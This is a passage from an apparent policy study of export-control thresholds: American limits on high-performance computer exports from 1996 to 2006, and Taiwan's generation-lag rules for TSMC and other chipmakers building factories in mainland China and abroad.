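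Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker, and that it was increasingly hard to name an application that strongly met all three premises. When the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing agency, announced the study, it said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That prediction was easy to get right, since the 1995 study had already put the uncontrollable level at twice that figure.

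### Country tiers and the 1996 limits

The administration used the study's figures when it rewrote the rules in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; from 2,000 for military users |
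| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and others | Sales essentially prohibited |

Officials classified each country by its weapons programmes, its own export controls, its relations with the United States, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, any United Nations sanctions against it and its licensing history.

The civilian limit for tier 3 was at the top of the range that gave away few applications. The military limit of 2,000 had no such basis, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen it when, according to their own study, nothing below 4,000 could be controlled. They may have chosen a low limit because it still made exporters apply for a licence when they knew the buyer was military, even if it could not stop a determined buyer.

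Which of the two limits applied depended on who the buyer was, and the exporter now had to find that out. In China it was often hard to tell a civilian customer from a military one without information that only the American government had. After the change, exporters sent computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

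The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Officials should expect such a fall when they raise a limit, and it doesn't show whether the sales that no longer needed a licence did any harm. But it means the government stopped looking at most of those sales in advance. Congress partly reversed this in November 1997 with a law that made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave agencies ten days to object.

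According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 required a licence.

### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The administration did not follow the advice to review the limit every year. It left the tier 3 limits alone for three and a half years and then raised the civilian one five times in two and a half:

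| Date | Civilian users (MTOPS) | Military users (MTOPS) | Rise in civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) | 1.8-fold |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | probably 12,500 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| Between August 2000 and January 2002 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

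The military figure for early 2000 is the level at which exporters had to notify the government. In the previous revision, that level was the same as the military limit. From August 2000, a single limit applied to both military and civilian users.

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. That is close to the 16-month doubling time of workstations in the late 1980s. The military limit rose 95-fold, doubling every 11 months.

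The limit rose unevenly. If computers kept doubling in speed every 16 months, a limit as strict as that of January 1996 would have been about 43,000 MTOPS by July 1999 and 76,000 by August 2000. The actual limits were 12,300 and 28,000, so both increases, which critics saw as a relaxation, left the limit stricter relative to computer speeds than it had been in 1996. Only the increase to 190,000 raised it above the equivalent figure, which by then was about 160,000.

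The limit for tier 2 was 1.4 to 1.6 times as high as the civilian limit for tier 3. If performance doubled every 15 months, that put Russia and China, in tier 3, only eight to eleven months behind tier 2 countries such as those in Latin America. COCOM had kept the Soviet bloc about four years behind China. In 2001 officials merged tier 2 into tier 1, which removed the tier 2 limit.

### Setting the line by the next product

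The figures make sense when compared with manufacturers' plans. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The industry told officials that a 6,100 MTOPS chip would arrive that autumn and that a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. It also expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials set the limit at 28,000, just above that computer's rating.

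The margin was less than 8%. With performance doubling every 15 months, computers improve by that much in about seven weeks. A limit set so slightly above a product that is still some months from sale will need replacing soon after the product arrives.

The July 1999 limits followed the same logic. GAO collected manufacturers' estimates for computers due in mid-2000. A computer with four of Intel's next Pentium processors would reach 6,250 MTOPS, and one with eight would reach 12,251. The new limits were slightly higher, at 6,500 MTOPS for military users and 12,300 for civilian users.

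In January 2002 officials used a much larger benchmark machine, a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. Between the 1999 limit and the 2002 one, the number of processors in the benchmark machine and the performance of each processor both rose about fourfold, so the larger machine raised the limit as much as the faster chips did. With eight processors, the 2002 limit would have been about 48,000 MTOPS. A rule that follows the mass market can therefore loosen faster than technology improves if officials also broaden what they count as the mass market.

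The forecast behind the 2002 limit was wrong as well. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would be selling such servers in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. The claim had come from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase in August 2001. The Commerce Department could have checked it with a formal study of foreign availability, but officials said the industry had already made its case informally and that the department lacked the staff and money for such studies.

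Few people in the restricted countries were trying to buy these computers. In 2001 the department received 16 applications to export computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, a workload it could surely have continued to handle each year. It approved 15 of them, six of which were for China.

### Could officials control computers below the line?

The administration's main argument throughout was that an export limit cannot be enforced if it is set below the performance of mass-market computers. Makers were about to produce tens of thousands of the processors in question each month. Inspectors could not track that many machines and were already struggling with their existing checks. By early 2002, more than 700 inspections of exported computers in China were still outstanding, partly because the Chinese government decided when they could take place. Even a completed inspection confirmed only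 a computer's location, not how its owner used it.

The Stanford study argued that once enough American computers were in circulation, they would reach tier 3 countries anyway, through dealers and second-hand sales. This is a separate issue from foreign availability, which GAO examined in 1998. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. Two of their three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and Russian, Chinese and Indian computers appeared to have limited capabilities.

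A buyer who could not import a finished computer could also assemble one from parts, which were easy to get. In 1999 American firms did not need a licence to send civilian users in China and Russia processors rated at up to 1,900 MTOPS, or most of the other components for computers with four or eight processors.

The same was true, on a larger scale, of clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on one problem over a network. (Many copies of an AI model working together raise a similar difficulty.) A technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, ten times the civilian limit at the time and two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, also had a cluster. In 2000 GAO called the whole system "ineffective"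 for this reason.

But a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS is not always as useful as a single computer with the same rating. The rating adds up what the processors could do and leaves out the time they spend waiting for one another. Clusters do well on work that divides into nearly independent pieces, but badly on work where each piece constantly needs results from the rest. Experts at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

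Officials never agreed on how much clusters mattered. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of manufacturers' large computers, and that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of machine. The State Department replied in 2002 that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, if sometimes a little more slowly, and that some of the restricted countries were among the best at writing cluster software. Offices within the Defense Department also disagreed with each other.

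GAO changed its emphasis as well. In 2000 it said that clusters had made the limit ineffective. In 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy computers that they had found difficult to build themselves. The two positions are compatible if the limit made computing power more expensive, slower and less reliable to get without denying it altogether, which is probably the fairest description of its effect by 2000. The value of that added difficulty depended on what the computers were for.

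### What the computers were for

The 1997 law required the president to tell Congress three things whenever he raised the limit: to what extent foreign countries could already get computers with performance between the old and new limits, every militarily significant use for computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed the reports of 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2006 and found fault with all of them, mostly in how they covered the military uses and their effects on security.

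The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications. A 1998 Defense and Commerce study, which officials had used to write the report, listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. Of these, 47 ran on computers between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000. The officials had relied on the study because their agency lacked the resources for its own review, but they reported on only three of its ten categories. The 172 applications didn't necessarily need computers as powerful as the ones they ran on, but the law required the report to cover all the uses, and it covered 13% of them.

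The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that high-performance computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme the most, especially if a ban on nuclear tests came into force. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers of 1,000–4,000 MTOPS than before, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data to work with. A country starting from scratch needed only personal computers to design a simple bomb. In April 2001, when the export limit for China was already above 10,000 MTOPS, the department added that computers with an effective performance at or above that level would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

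The Defense Department told GAO that military uses of computers were "almost ubiquitous" and that many of them could run on almost any computer. If this is right, any limit would allow the export of some computers with military uses, and a complete list of those uses would not tell officials where to set the limit. They could only set it by considering which computers they could still withhold. In 2002, defense officials told GAO that they had based the figure of 190,000 on the market and their view of what they could control. This meant they were still using the floor from the Stanford method, which reflects what can be controlled, but no longer its ceiling.

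The State Department accepted that the 2001 report had gaps but thought they did not change its conclusion. The auditors pointed out that computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. They saw this as a reason to study the effects before allowing the exports, while State officials thought it suggested that there was little left to protect.

The administration had the stronger argument about the long run, since no government was going to keep ordinary office servers out of China for a decade. But the auditors' case was better on the 2002 increase, because those servers were not yet ordinary and hardly any companies made them. Delaying Chinese weapons designers was the main thing the limit could still achieve, yet the reports did not include an estimate of how much an extra year or two would have hindered them.

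### Proposals to index the limit

From 1999 to 2002, officials in effect informally indexed the limit to the performance of mass-market chips. They multiplied the next chip's performance by a number of processors and set the limit just above the result. In 2000 GAO collected several proposals to do this by rule, much as the 1991 subpanel had advised.

Sandia National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested that the commerce secretary determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The limit would be a multiple of the performance of one such processor. A manufacturer would have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 computers of a new type at home before it could export them freely. This rule would have prevented the mistake of January 2002 because it relied on sales rather than forecasts. A market research firm told the auditors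 that nobody had shipped a 32-processor Itanium server in the first three months of that year.

Some experts wanted to base the limit on the Top500 list, requiring an export licence for any computer fast enough to make the list or, alternatively, its top 250 or top 100. The limit would change twice a year, when the list was updated, without any official having to act. In 1995, a limit at 250th place would have been close to the Stanford authors' floor.

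The simplest idea was to require a licence for any computer with eight or more processors. The performance allowed without a licence would then rise as chips improved. But the industry could not agree on what a processor was, and a computer with a single unusually powerful processor would not need a licence.

The government adopted none of these. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some manufacturers doubted that officials could keep up with the market even with a formula. A government official raised the more basic objection that a limit set from sales data would not be based on national security interests. The same is true of every relative limit, and of a limit that officials set by reading Intel's product plans.

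Indexing would also have needed a new law, because the 1997 act wrote MTOPS into the statute and required a justification for each increase. Congress wanted to slow officials down, and an automatic rule would have let the limit rise without a review.

### Weighted teraflops

By 2000 hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure. A processor's rating depended almost entirely on its clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. The rating left out how fast the processor could fetch data from memory and how well the processors in a computer were connected. In 1997 a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that the performance of real computers differed from their ratings by a factor of two. If performance doubles every 15 months, an error of that size equals more than a year of progress, so two computers with the same rating could be a generation apart in practice.

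In 2004 the Commerce Department convened a panel of experts, as GAO had asked four years earlier, and they agreed on a new formula called adjusted peak performance. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a teraflop being a trillion floating-point operations per second. The formula takes each processor's peak rate *R* on numbers at least 64 bits long, multiplies it by a weight *W*, and adds up the results:

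APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. The weights were meant to distinguish special-order supercomputers, many of which used vector processors, from large collections of ordinary chips. In February 2006 President Bush replaced the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with one of 0.75 WT. A computer with vector processors reached that limit at a peak of 0.83 teraflops, and one with ordinary processors at 2.5 teraflops. In effect, the new measure set a stricter limit for vector computers, which were the hardest to replace with a cluster.

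The new limit was also a large relaxation. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries, with extensive conditions on their use. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. The auditors could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other figures they considered, because nobody had written down the steps. The officials had relied heavily on the Top500 list, whose entries come from the computers' owners and makers.

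The Commerce Department replied that the list was the best source available, and that 360 of the 500 computers on it were by then clusters. Defense officials said that they had found its figures consistent with their own tests, but did not show how many computers they had compared. In May 2006 they also warned that small servers, which factories in Taiwan, China and elsewhere mass-produced, would soon exceed 190,000 MTOPS. More than four years earlier, the administration had justified that limit by saying that computers that fast were about to be everywhere. The limit was thus years ahead of the market for small servers. The 28,000 limit had been about seven weeks of progress above its benchmark machine.

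Commerce officials had already approved two more computers above 0.75 WT, and they predicted that applications would drop for a while and then climb again as technology improved. Governments have since raised the limit several times without changing the unit. By 2023 it was 70 WT, 93 times the 2006 limit, on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded COCOM. The measure has also lost much of its relevance to the most sought-after hardware, because it counts only arithmetic on long numbers, while AI chips do most of their work on much shorter ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted those chips under separate limits.

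## Taiwan's limits on chip factories in mainland China

Taiwan restricted where its own companies could build chip factories, so its rules concerned the equipment and know-how for making chips, while COCOM and the United States restricted sales of finished computers. The National Academies subpanel had wanted to control production equipment for much longer than finished machines. Between 2002 and 2015, Taiwan replaced a fixed threshold for factories in mainland China with a relative lag, first of two generations and then of one.

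A factory's process node is a nominal measure of the smallest features it can put on a chip. Smaller features let designers fit more transistors into the same area. A micron is 1,000 nanometres, and the main nodes after 0.25 micron were 0.18 and 0.13 micron, then 90, 65, 45, 28, 20 and 16 nanometres. Factories also differ in the size of their wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. A 12-inch wafer yields 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one and cuts costs by 30% once the factory is in volume production, according to IT World Canada's *Taiwan eases restrictions on China chip investments*. Manufacturers run their finest processes on 12-inch wafers.

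### From "no haste, be patient" to the 2002 opening

On 14 September 1996 President Lee Teng-hui told Taiwanese businesses to follow a policy of "no haste, be patient" in China. According to the *Investigation Report* (2025) of the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, business groups questioned the policy at once. Chipmakers could not build factories in China at all.

Despite the ban, several new chipmakers with Taiwanese backing set up in mainland China from 1999, according to *The Transfer of the High-Tech Semiconductor Industry under Globalisation* (Yi, 2004), a study by a Taiwanese foreign ministry official. The most successful was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Taiwan's two big contract chipmakers, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), wanted to build in China too, partly to stop such rivals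 from growing.

Yi collected the arguments on both sides. Supporters of easing the limits said that factories in China could win orders for cheap, mature chips while the advanced work stayed in Taiwan, and that foreign companies would take the market if Taiwan's did not. Opponents feared that capital, engineers and jobs would follow the factories. They also pointed out that chip technology has military uses, and that economic dependence would give Beijing political leverage.

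Premier Yu Shyi-kun announced a compromise in March 2002. Companies could build factories for 8-inch wafers in China once their 12-inch factories in Taiwan had reached volume production, and the government would allow no more than three of the 8-inch factories by 2005.

### The August 2002 conditions

The Ministry of Economic Affairs issued detailed conditions on 9 August 2002. TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002), a Taiwanese law firm's summary, gives the main ones:

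- The applicant had to be a Taiwanese chipmaker whose 12-inch factory in Taiwan had begun "basic mass production", which meant that customers had approved its process and it had shipped their orders.
- The parent company had to keep control of the Chinese one, along with any intellectual property that properly belonged to the parent.
- The Chinese factory could use nothing finer than a 0.25-micron process.
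- Companies that moved equipment from an old factory had priority.

After getting an investment permit, a company also needed an export permit from a separate group of experts. Once the factory was running, its owner had to send the ministry regular reports on finances, technology, use of capacity, sales, research and staff. If a company reported late or falsely, officials could cancel its permit, reject its later applications and ask other agencies to stop its research subsidies and loans. They could therefore punish the parent company at home, a power American officials never had over Russian or Chinese computer buyers.

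The conditions combined a fixed threshold with a form of relative lag. A company had to have a more advanced factory in Taiwan before it could take older technology to China, but it had to meet this requirement only when it applied. The limit in China stayed at 0.25 micron however far the company's Taiwanese factories advanced afterwards.

TSMC applied first. Officials approved the first stage in February 2003 and the second in May 2004, after checking that TSMC's 12-inch production in Taiwan had reached an economic scale. The company's Shanghai factory began production that October.

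### The 0.25-micron limit grows old

According to Yi, most Taiwanese chipmakers could mass-produce at 0.35 micron by 1996, and the leaders had reached 90 nanometres by 2004. That is four nodes in eight years, which puts 0.25 micron at about 1998, 0.18 at about 2000 and 0.13 at about 2002. The limit was therefore about four years behind Taiwan's best when the ministry set it, and about six by the time TSMC's Shanghai factory opened.

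TSMC at first said that 0.25-micron technology was enough to meet Chinese demand. By January 2005, its chief executive was saying that 80% of its customers were moving to 0.18 or 0.13 micron, according to *Semiconductors* (2005), a diplomatic cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. By then, SMIC could make memory chips at 90 nanometres, three nodes past the limit on its Taiwanese competitors. Stan Shih, the retired head of the computer maker Acer, blamed Taiwan's restrictions for the success of Chinese chipmakers. TSMC attributed at least part of SMIC's success to theft and sued it in the United States.

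Two Taiwanese memory chip makers, Powerchip and ProMOS, applied in the last week of 2004 to build the other two factories. Taipei Times (2005) reported that ProMOS still expected to make some money at 0.25 micron. The ministry took two years to approve the applications. By August 2006, the 0.25-micron limit was "four generations behind" the most advanced chips in mass production, according to another cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *Cross-Strait Semiconductor Investment* (2006). At two years a generation, the lag had doubled to eight years.

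American pressure doesn't explain why the limit went unchanged for so long. The Control Yuan reports that American officials visited Taipei in 2003 to urge control of high-tech exports to China. But by 2005, when Taiwanese officials asked how the United States would react to a 0.18-micron limit, American diplomats privately thought Taiwan's rules were in some ways stricter than American rules, and favoured relaxing them modestly.

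Taiwanese politics explains more of the timing. On 1 August 2006 the economics minister, Hwang Ing-san, said that rules for 0.18 micron would come by the end of the month. Hwang lost his job two days later, and his successor said the government needed more time. An official at the Investment Commission, the ministry's licensing body, told the Americans that the decision would depend mainly on the political environment.

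On 29 December 2006, the government approved TSMC's request to use the 0.18 micron process. TSMC had begun moving suitable equipment to China in anticipation, according to Montgomery, a trade journalist. In its announcement, TSMC (2006) said it would continue to expand in Taiwan, where it was working towards 65, 45 and 32 nanometres. The new limit was one node finer than the old one, but the best factories had advanced by two nodes since 2002. The lag was therefore nearly seven years after the relaxation, longer than when the rules began.

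### Two generations behind

Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008 and promised better relations with China. *Taiwan May Loosen Restrictions on China Chip Investments* (2009) reported that Ma was "not excluding the possibility" of 12-inch factories there. But in January 2010 the economics ministry wanted to keep the ban on such factories because it saw no urgency in lifting it, according to AFP's *Taiwan lets chip firms invest in China* (2010).

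The rules that followed in February 2010 introduced a relative lag. *Taiwan Will Allow LCD, Chip Investments in China* (2010) reported that chipmakers could apply to build or invest in Chinese factories two generations less advanced than their own in Taiwan. For TSMC this meant processes as fine as 90 nanometres. But any factory they built in China still had to use wafers of 8 inches or smaller. Since the finest processes needed 12-inch wafers, this restriction would soon keep new factories from using the most advanced processes that the two-generation lag allowed.

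The ministry also let companies buy shares in Chinese chipmakers. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Time for Taiwan to Act on Comprehensive Cross-Strait Technology Investment Guidelines* (2010) noted that this legalised the stakes that TSMC already held in SMIC and that UMC held in He Jian, another Chinese chipmaker. In 2005, many in the industry already believed that UMC was using its ties with He Jian to get around the rules. The government approved TSMC's stake in SMIC in June 2010, DigiTimes reported. SMIC had been running a 12-inch factory since at least January 2005, so TSMC could now legally own part of a company with the kind of factory that TSMC itself could not build in China.

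Even if a new generation arrives every two years, a two-generation lag varies between four and six years. When a new generation enters production in Taiwan, the technology two generations behind is four years old, and it ages until the next generation arrives. In general, if generations come *g* years apart, the newest technology permitted under a *k*-generation lag is between *kg* and (*k* + 1)*g* years old. In February 2010 the lag was about six years, the top of the range. TSMC had been able to produce at 90 nanometres since 2004, and DigiTimes expected it to start making 28-nanometre chips in mid-2010 at the earliest.

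According to IndustryWeek's *Taiwan Hi-tech Firms Rush to Exploit Relaxed China Rules*, TSMC planned to upgrade its Shanghai factory only to 0.13 micron, saying it had to match foreign competitors that had already upgraded. Investment Commission officials who visited the factory in August 2015 wrote in the commission's *Report on Cross-Strait Exchange Activities* (2015) that about 70% of its production still used 0.18 and 0.15 micron. Customers still wanted chips made with these older processes, so the process limit was probably not the factory's main constraint by then.

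Display-panel makers got a similar rule at the same time. They could build three large-panel factories in China, each at least one generation behind a factory at home. Chimei, which had an 8.5-generation factory in Taiwan, could build only a 7.5-generation one in China and said that would not make it more competitive. The lag requirement lasted about a year. Taipei Times (2011) reported that the ministry dropped it in March 2011 and let companies use their best technology in China once their Taiwanese factories had begun mass production with it. The change came too late for another panel maker, AU Optronics, which had waited so long for Taiwan's approval that it missed out on three Chinese licences.

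### One generation behind

By December 2014, Taiwanese chipmakers could own 12-inch factories in China only by taking them over or buying shares, and the technology still had to be two generations old, according to Liu's *TSMC Plans 300mm Fab Amid China's Policy to Foster Own Chip Sector* (2014). UMC was joining a venture with the city government of Xiamen. TSMC preferred to own a factory outright to better protect its trade secrets. Its chairman, Morris Chang, raised the matter with a former vice president in 2014 and with the premier in July 2015.

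In August 2015 Taiwan's economics ministry proposed letting companies wholly own 12-inch wafer factories in China, and it amended the rules on 4 September. It would approve no more than three factories, and each had to use technology one generation behind the company's most advanced. *MOEA eases China investment rule* (Li) reports the reasons given by the deputy economics minister, Shen Jong-chin. TSMC had asked for the change several times after Intel and Samsung built 12-inch factories in China, and Beijing was planning to raise 120 billion yuan (about $19 billion) for its chip industry. Shen also said that Taiwan's panel makers had failed to secure a share of the Chinese market and that chipmakers must not fail in the same way.

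The ministry also set other conditions to keep investment in Taiwan. Liu (2015), in *Taiwan to Ease Restrictions on 12-inch Fab Investment in Mainland China*, reported that companies could not finance the factories with Taiwanese bank loans or cut jobs in Taiwan to build them, and had to propose matching investments at home. Few companies apart from TSMC could meet these terms.

Officials argued that investment in China had done no harm so far. Since 2003 TSMC had added 20,170 employees in Taiwan and only 2,663 in China, and Taiwan had 73% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2014. These figures come from years when TSMC's only factory in China was an old 8-inch one, so they don't show what effect a modern 12-inch factory would have.

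Liu reported that TSMC's newest commercial process was 16 nanometres, which made the company eligible to take its 20-nanometre process to China. Under the earlier two-generation rule, it could have taken only its 28-nanometre process, which was then up to five years old. The 20-nanometre process was little more than a year old. Lipsky (2015) reported in *TSMC outlines 16nm, 10nm plans* that TSMC had started volume production at 16 nanometres only a year after 20. Together, the rule change and TSMC's schedule shortened the lag far more than a single generation would suggest. Taiwan would still have kept some performance advantage, since TSMC (2014) said that its improved 16-nanometre process ran 40% faster than the 20-nanometre one, or used half the power at the same speed.

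### TSMC's factory in Nanjing

In December 2015, TSMC (2015) announced that it had applied to build a wholly owned factory in Nanjing. From the second half of 2018, the factory would use TSMC's 16-nanometre process, the newest it had in volume production, rather than the 20-nanometre one. Officials apparently judged the one-generation lag by what TSMC would be making in Taiwan when the factory opened. TSMC was planning a 10-nanometre factory there, so the Nanjing factory would be behind by then. If that is how they judged it, a company can get approval to use its best current technology by promising to have something better later.

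TSMC signed an agreement with Nanjing's city government in March 2016 to build a factory with an expected cost of $3 billion and a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC, 2016). Construction began that July, and by December 2017 TSMC expected to ship the first chips in May 2018, about six months early (Taipei Times, 2017). The factory opened with half its planned capacity, according to Gizchina's *TSMC's new Nanjing foundry to focus on 16nm chips*. Its 16-nanometre process falls just outside the list of core technologies that Taiwan has protected since 2023, which covers chip processes at 14 nanometres and below.

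TSMC started volume production at 16 nanometres in Taiwan in the middle of 2015, and the same process reached China just under three years later. Building the factory took much of that time. TSMC's Shanghai factory had also started production more than two years after the August 2002 rules. Even when the legal lag for factories is very short, the actual lag is therefore two or three years, a delay that a seller of finished computers would not face.

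### Competition and politics

The lag on paper changed as follows:

| Date | Finest process allowed in China | In production in Taiwan from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | 0.25 micron | about 1998 | about 4 years |
| August 2006 | 0.25 micron | about 1998 | about 8 years |
| December 2006 | 0.18 micron | about 2000 | nearly 7 years |
| February 2010 | 90 nanometres | 2004 | about 6 years |
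| August 2015, old rule | 28 nanometres | mid-2010 at the earliest | up to 5 years |
| September 2015, new rule | 20 nanometres | mid-2014 | just over 1 year |

The table applies the two-year estimate to the processes from 1998 and 2000. The figures for 2015 apply to TSMC, because each company's limit depended on its own technology.

The government kept allowing finer processes because of competition. Companies complained that rivals in China were using better technology than Taiwan allowed them to use there, and officials eventually accepted the argument. The argument is a version of foreign availability, a principle in American export law. Yi suggested in 2004 that Taiwan borrow it.

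But competition doesn't explain the timing of the earlier changes well. SMIC had reached 90 nanometres almost two years before Taiwan allowed its companies to use even 0.18-micron (180-nanometre) technology in China. The larger relaxation of 2010 followed the election of a president who wanted closer ties with China. Even then, the ministry refused to allow new 12-inch factories, although the business council was asking it to let Taiwanese companies use whatever technology other foreign companies already used in China.

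In 2015 competition probably mattered more than politics. Ma had been president for seven years, while Samsung's 12-inch factory and Beijing's chip fund were recent. Taiwan's exports had also been falling for six months, which made it harder to refuse its most successful company. Shen's reasons were all commercial, and none concerned how China's armed forces might use 20-nanometre chips.

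## Taiwan's rule that overseas chip factories stay behind those at home

Taiwan wrote its limits for mainland China into regulations. For the rest of the world, officials describe a similar rule, N-1 or N-2, under which TSMC's overseas factories must stay one or two generations behind its best ones at home. The rule matters most for the United States, where TSMC is building several factories in Phoenix, Arizona. Unlike COCOM's lag, which applied to its members' adversaries, this one would apply to the country whose support Taiwan needs most.

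### What the law requires

On 5 December 2023 the government published a list of 22 "national core key technologies". One entry covers chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, along with the gases, chemicals and equipment used for it, according to the Control Yuan. The list is enforced through the National Security Act, which the legislature amended in 2022 to punish economic espionage. Anyone who steals or misuses trade secrets in a listed technology for certain foreign interests faces three to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million), according to *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*, a legal summary posted by Nenni.

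The list doesn't stop TSMC from taking its own process to its own factory abroad. The National Science and Technology Council, which compiled it, said existing rules would still govern overseas investment, factories, exports and technical cooperation, as Chuang and Lin reported in *Taiwan chip foundries' existing China investment not affected*. The list's 14-nanometre threshold is also fixed. TSMC was already mass-producing 3-nanometre chips when the list appeared, so the list covered its newest process and several older generations.

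The government's direct power over a factory abroad comes from its review of overseas investments. A company needs approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before it invests more than NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million) abroad, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a legal guide. Chip factories cost far more than that. On 4 December 2026, for example, the ministry approved TSMC's investment of about $1.88 billion in a Japanese venture with Sony, the financial news site Anue reported. But the threshold is the same however advanced the factory is.

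In April 2025 the legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which governs these reviews. Under the official text, a company would also need prior approval to invest in certain countries, industries or technologies. The ministry could refuse or attach conditions if an investment affected national security, harmed the economy or interfered with Taiwan's international agreements, or if the company had broken labour law and not settled the resulting dispute. If one of these problems appeared later, the ministry could order changes and, in serious cases, make the company withdraw the investment.

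The article doesn't mention generations, nanometres or TSMC. The ministry has to specify the countries, industries and technologies in regulations. heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* noted that the text was general, although its main target was TSMC.

The fines are small for a company of TSMC's size. A company that invested without approval would be fined up to NT$1 million, then up to NT$10 million each time it ignored an order to correct the violation. The larger fine is about US$300,000, and TSMC's 2026 capital budget averages about that much every three minutes. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Rethinking Taiwan’s Investment Security Strategy* also judged the fines too low to deter large companies, though it cited only the lower cap. The power to order a withdrawal is a much more serious threat, if a government is willing to use it against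 the country's most important company.

These powers don't appear to be in force yet. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) notes that the cabinet must set the date when Article 22 and its fines take effect. According to SemiWiki, the ministry planned to write the regulations within six months, which would have allowed a start at the end of 2025. In November 2025, the lawyer Chen Yen-po said the ministry had still not updated them. The legal summary Nenni posted, online in May 2026, also described the new system as not yet in force because the regulations were missing.

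In the same interview, which appeared in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan urged to tighten outbound FDI rules amid rising geopolitical tensions* (2025), Chen said that TSMC's Nanjing factory was its only overseas factory under specific restrictions and that its other investments abroad were largely unregulated. A written generation lag therefore exists only for mainland China. Elsewhere, the lag is a policy that ministers have stated publicly in several different ways.

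### From N-1 to N-2 in a year

In November 2024 the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that TSMC was not yet allowed to make 2-nanometre chips abroad. He acknowledged that the company planned to do so eventually, but said its core technology would stay in Taiwan. Two months later he dropped the restriction. "Those were old rules," he told reporters, according to Data Center Dynamics, and companies should decide for themselves based on their technological progress. He said TSMC would consider its options cautiously and would not give in to pressure from the incoming Trump administration.

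Kuo referred to "old rules", but Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* reported that Taiwan's regulations had not explicitly required overseas chipmaking processes to lag behind those at home. He could therefore drop the restriction at a press appearance without amending any regulations.

In March 2025 TSMC announced it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, on top of the $65 billion it had already promised. Many people in Taiwan feared that the country would lose its technological lead. The following month, as the legislature passed the new Article 22, Premier Cho Jung-tai said that N-1 would apply to TSMC's American factories. The ministry had published a draft that included Article 22 in October 2024, before TSMC's announcement, according to a Deloitte Taiwan tax bulletin. But the investment probably helped the amendment pass. The Global Taiwan Institute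 says that companies disliked the reform at first and that support grew partly because of anxiety over TSMC's plans.

In November 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, described a stricter rule, N-2. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* treated it as a new export policy under consideration. In twelve months, officials had gone from N-1 to no limit, back to N-1 and then to N-2, without changing the text of any regulation.

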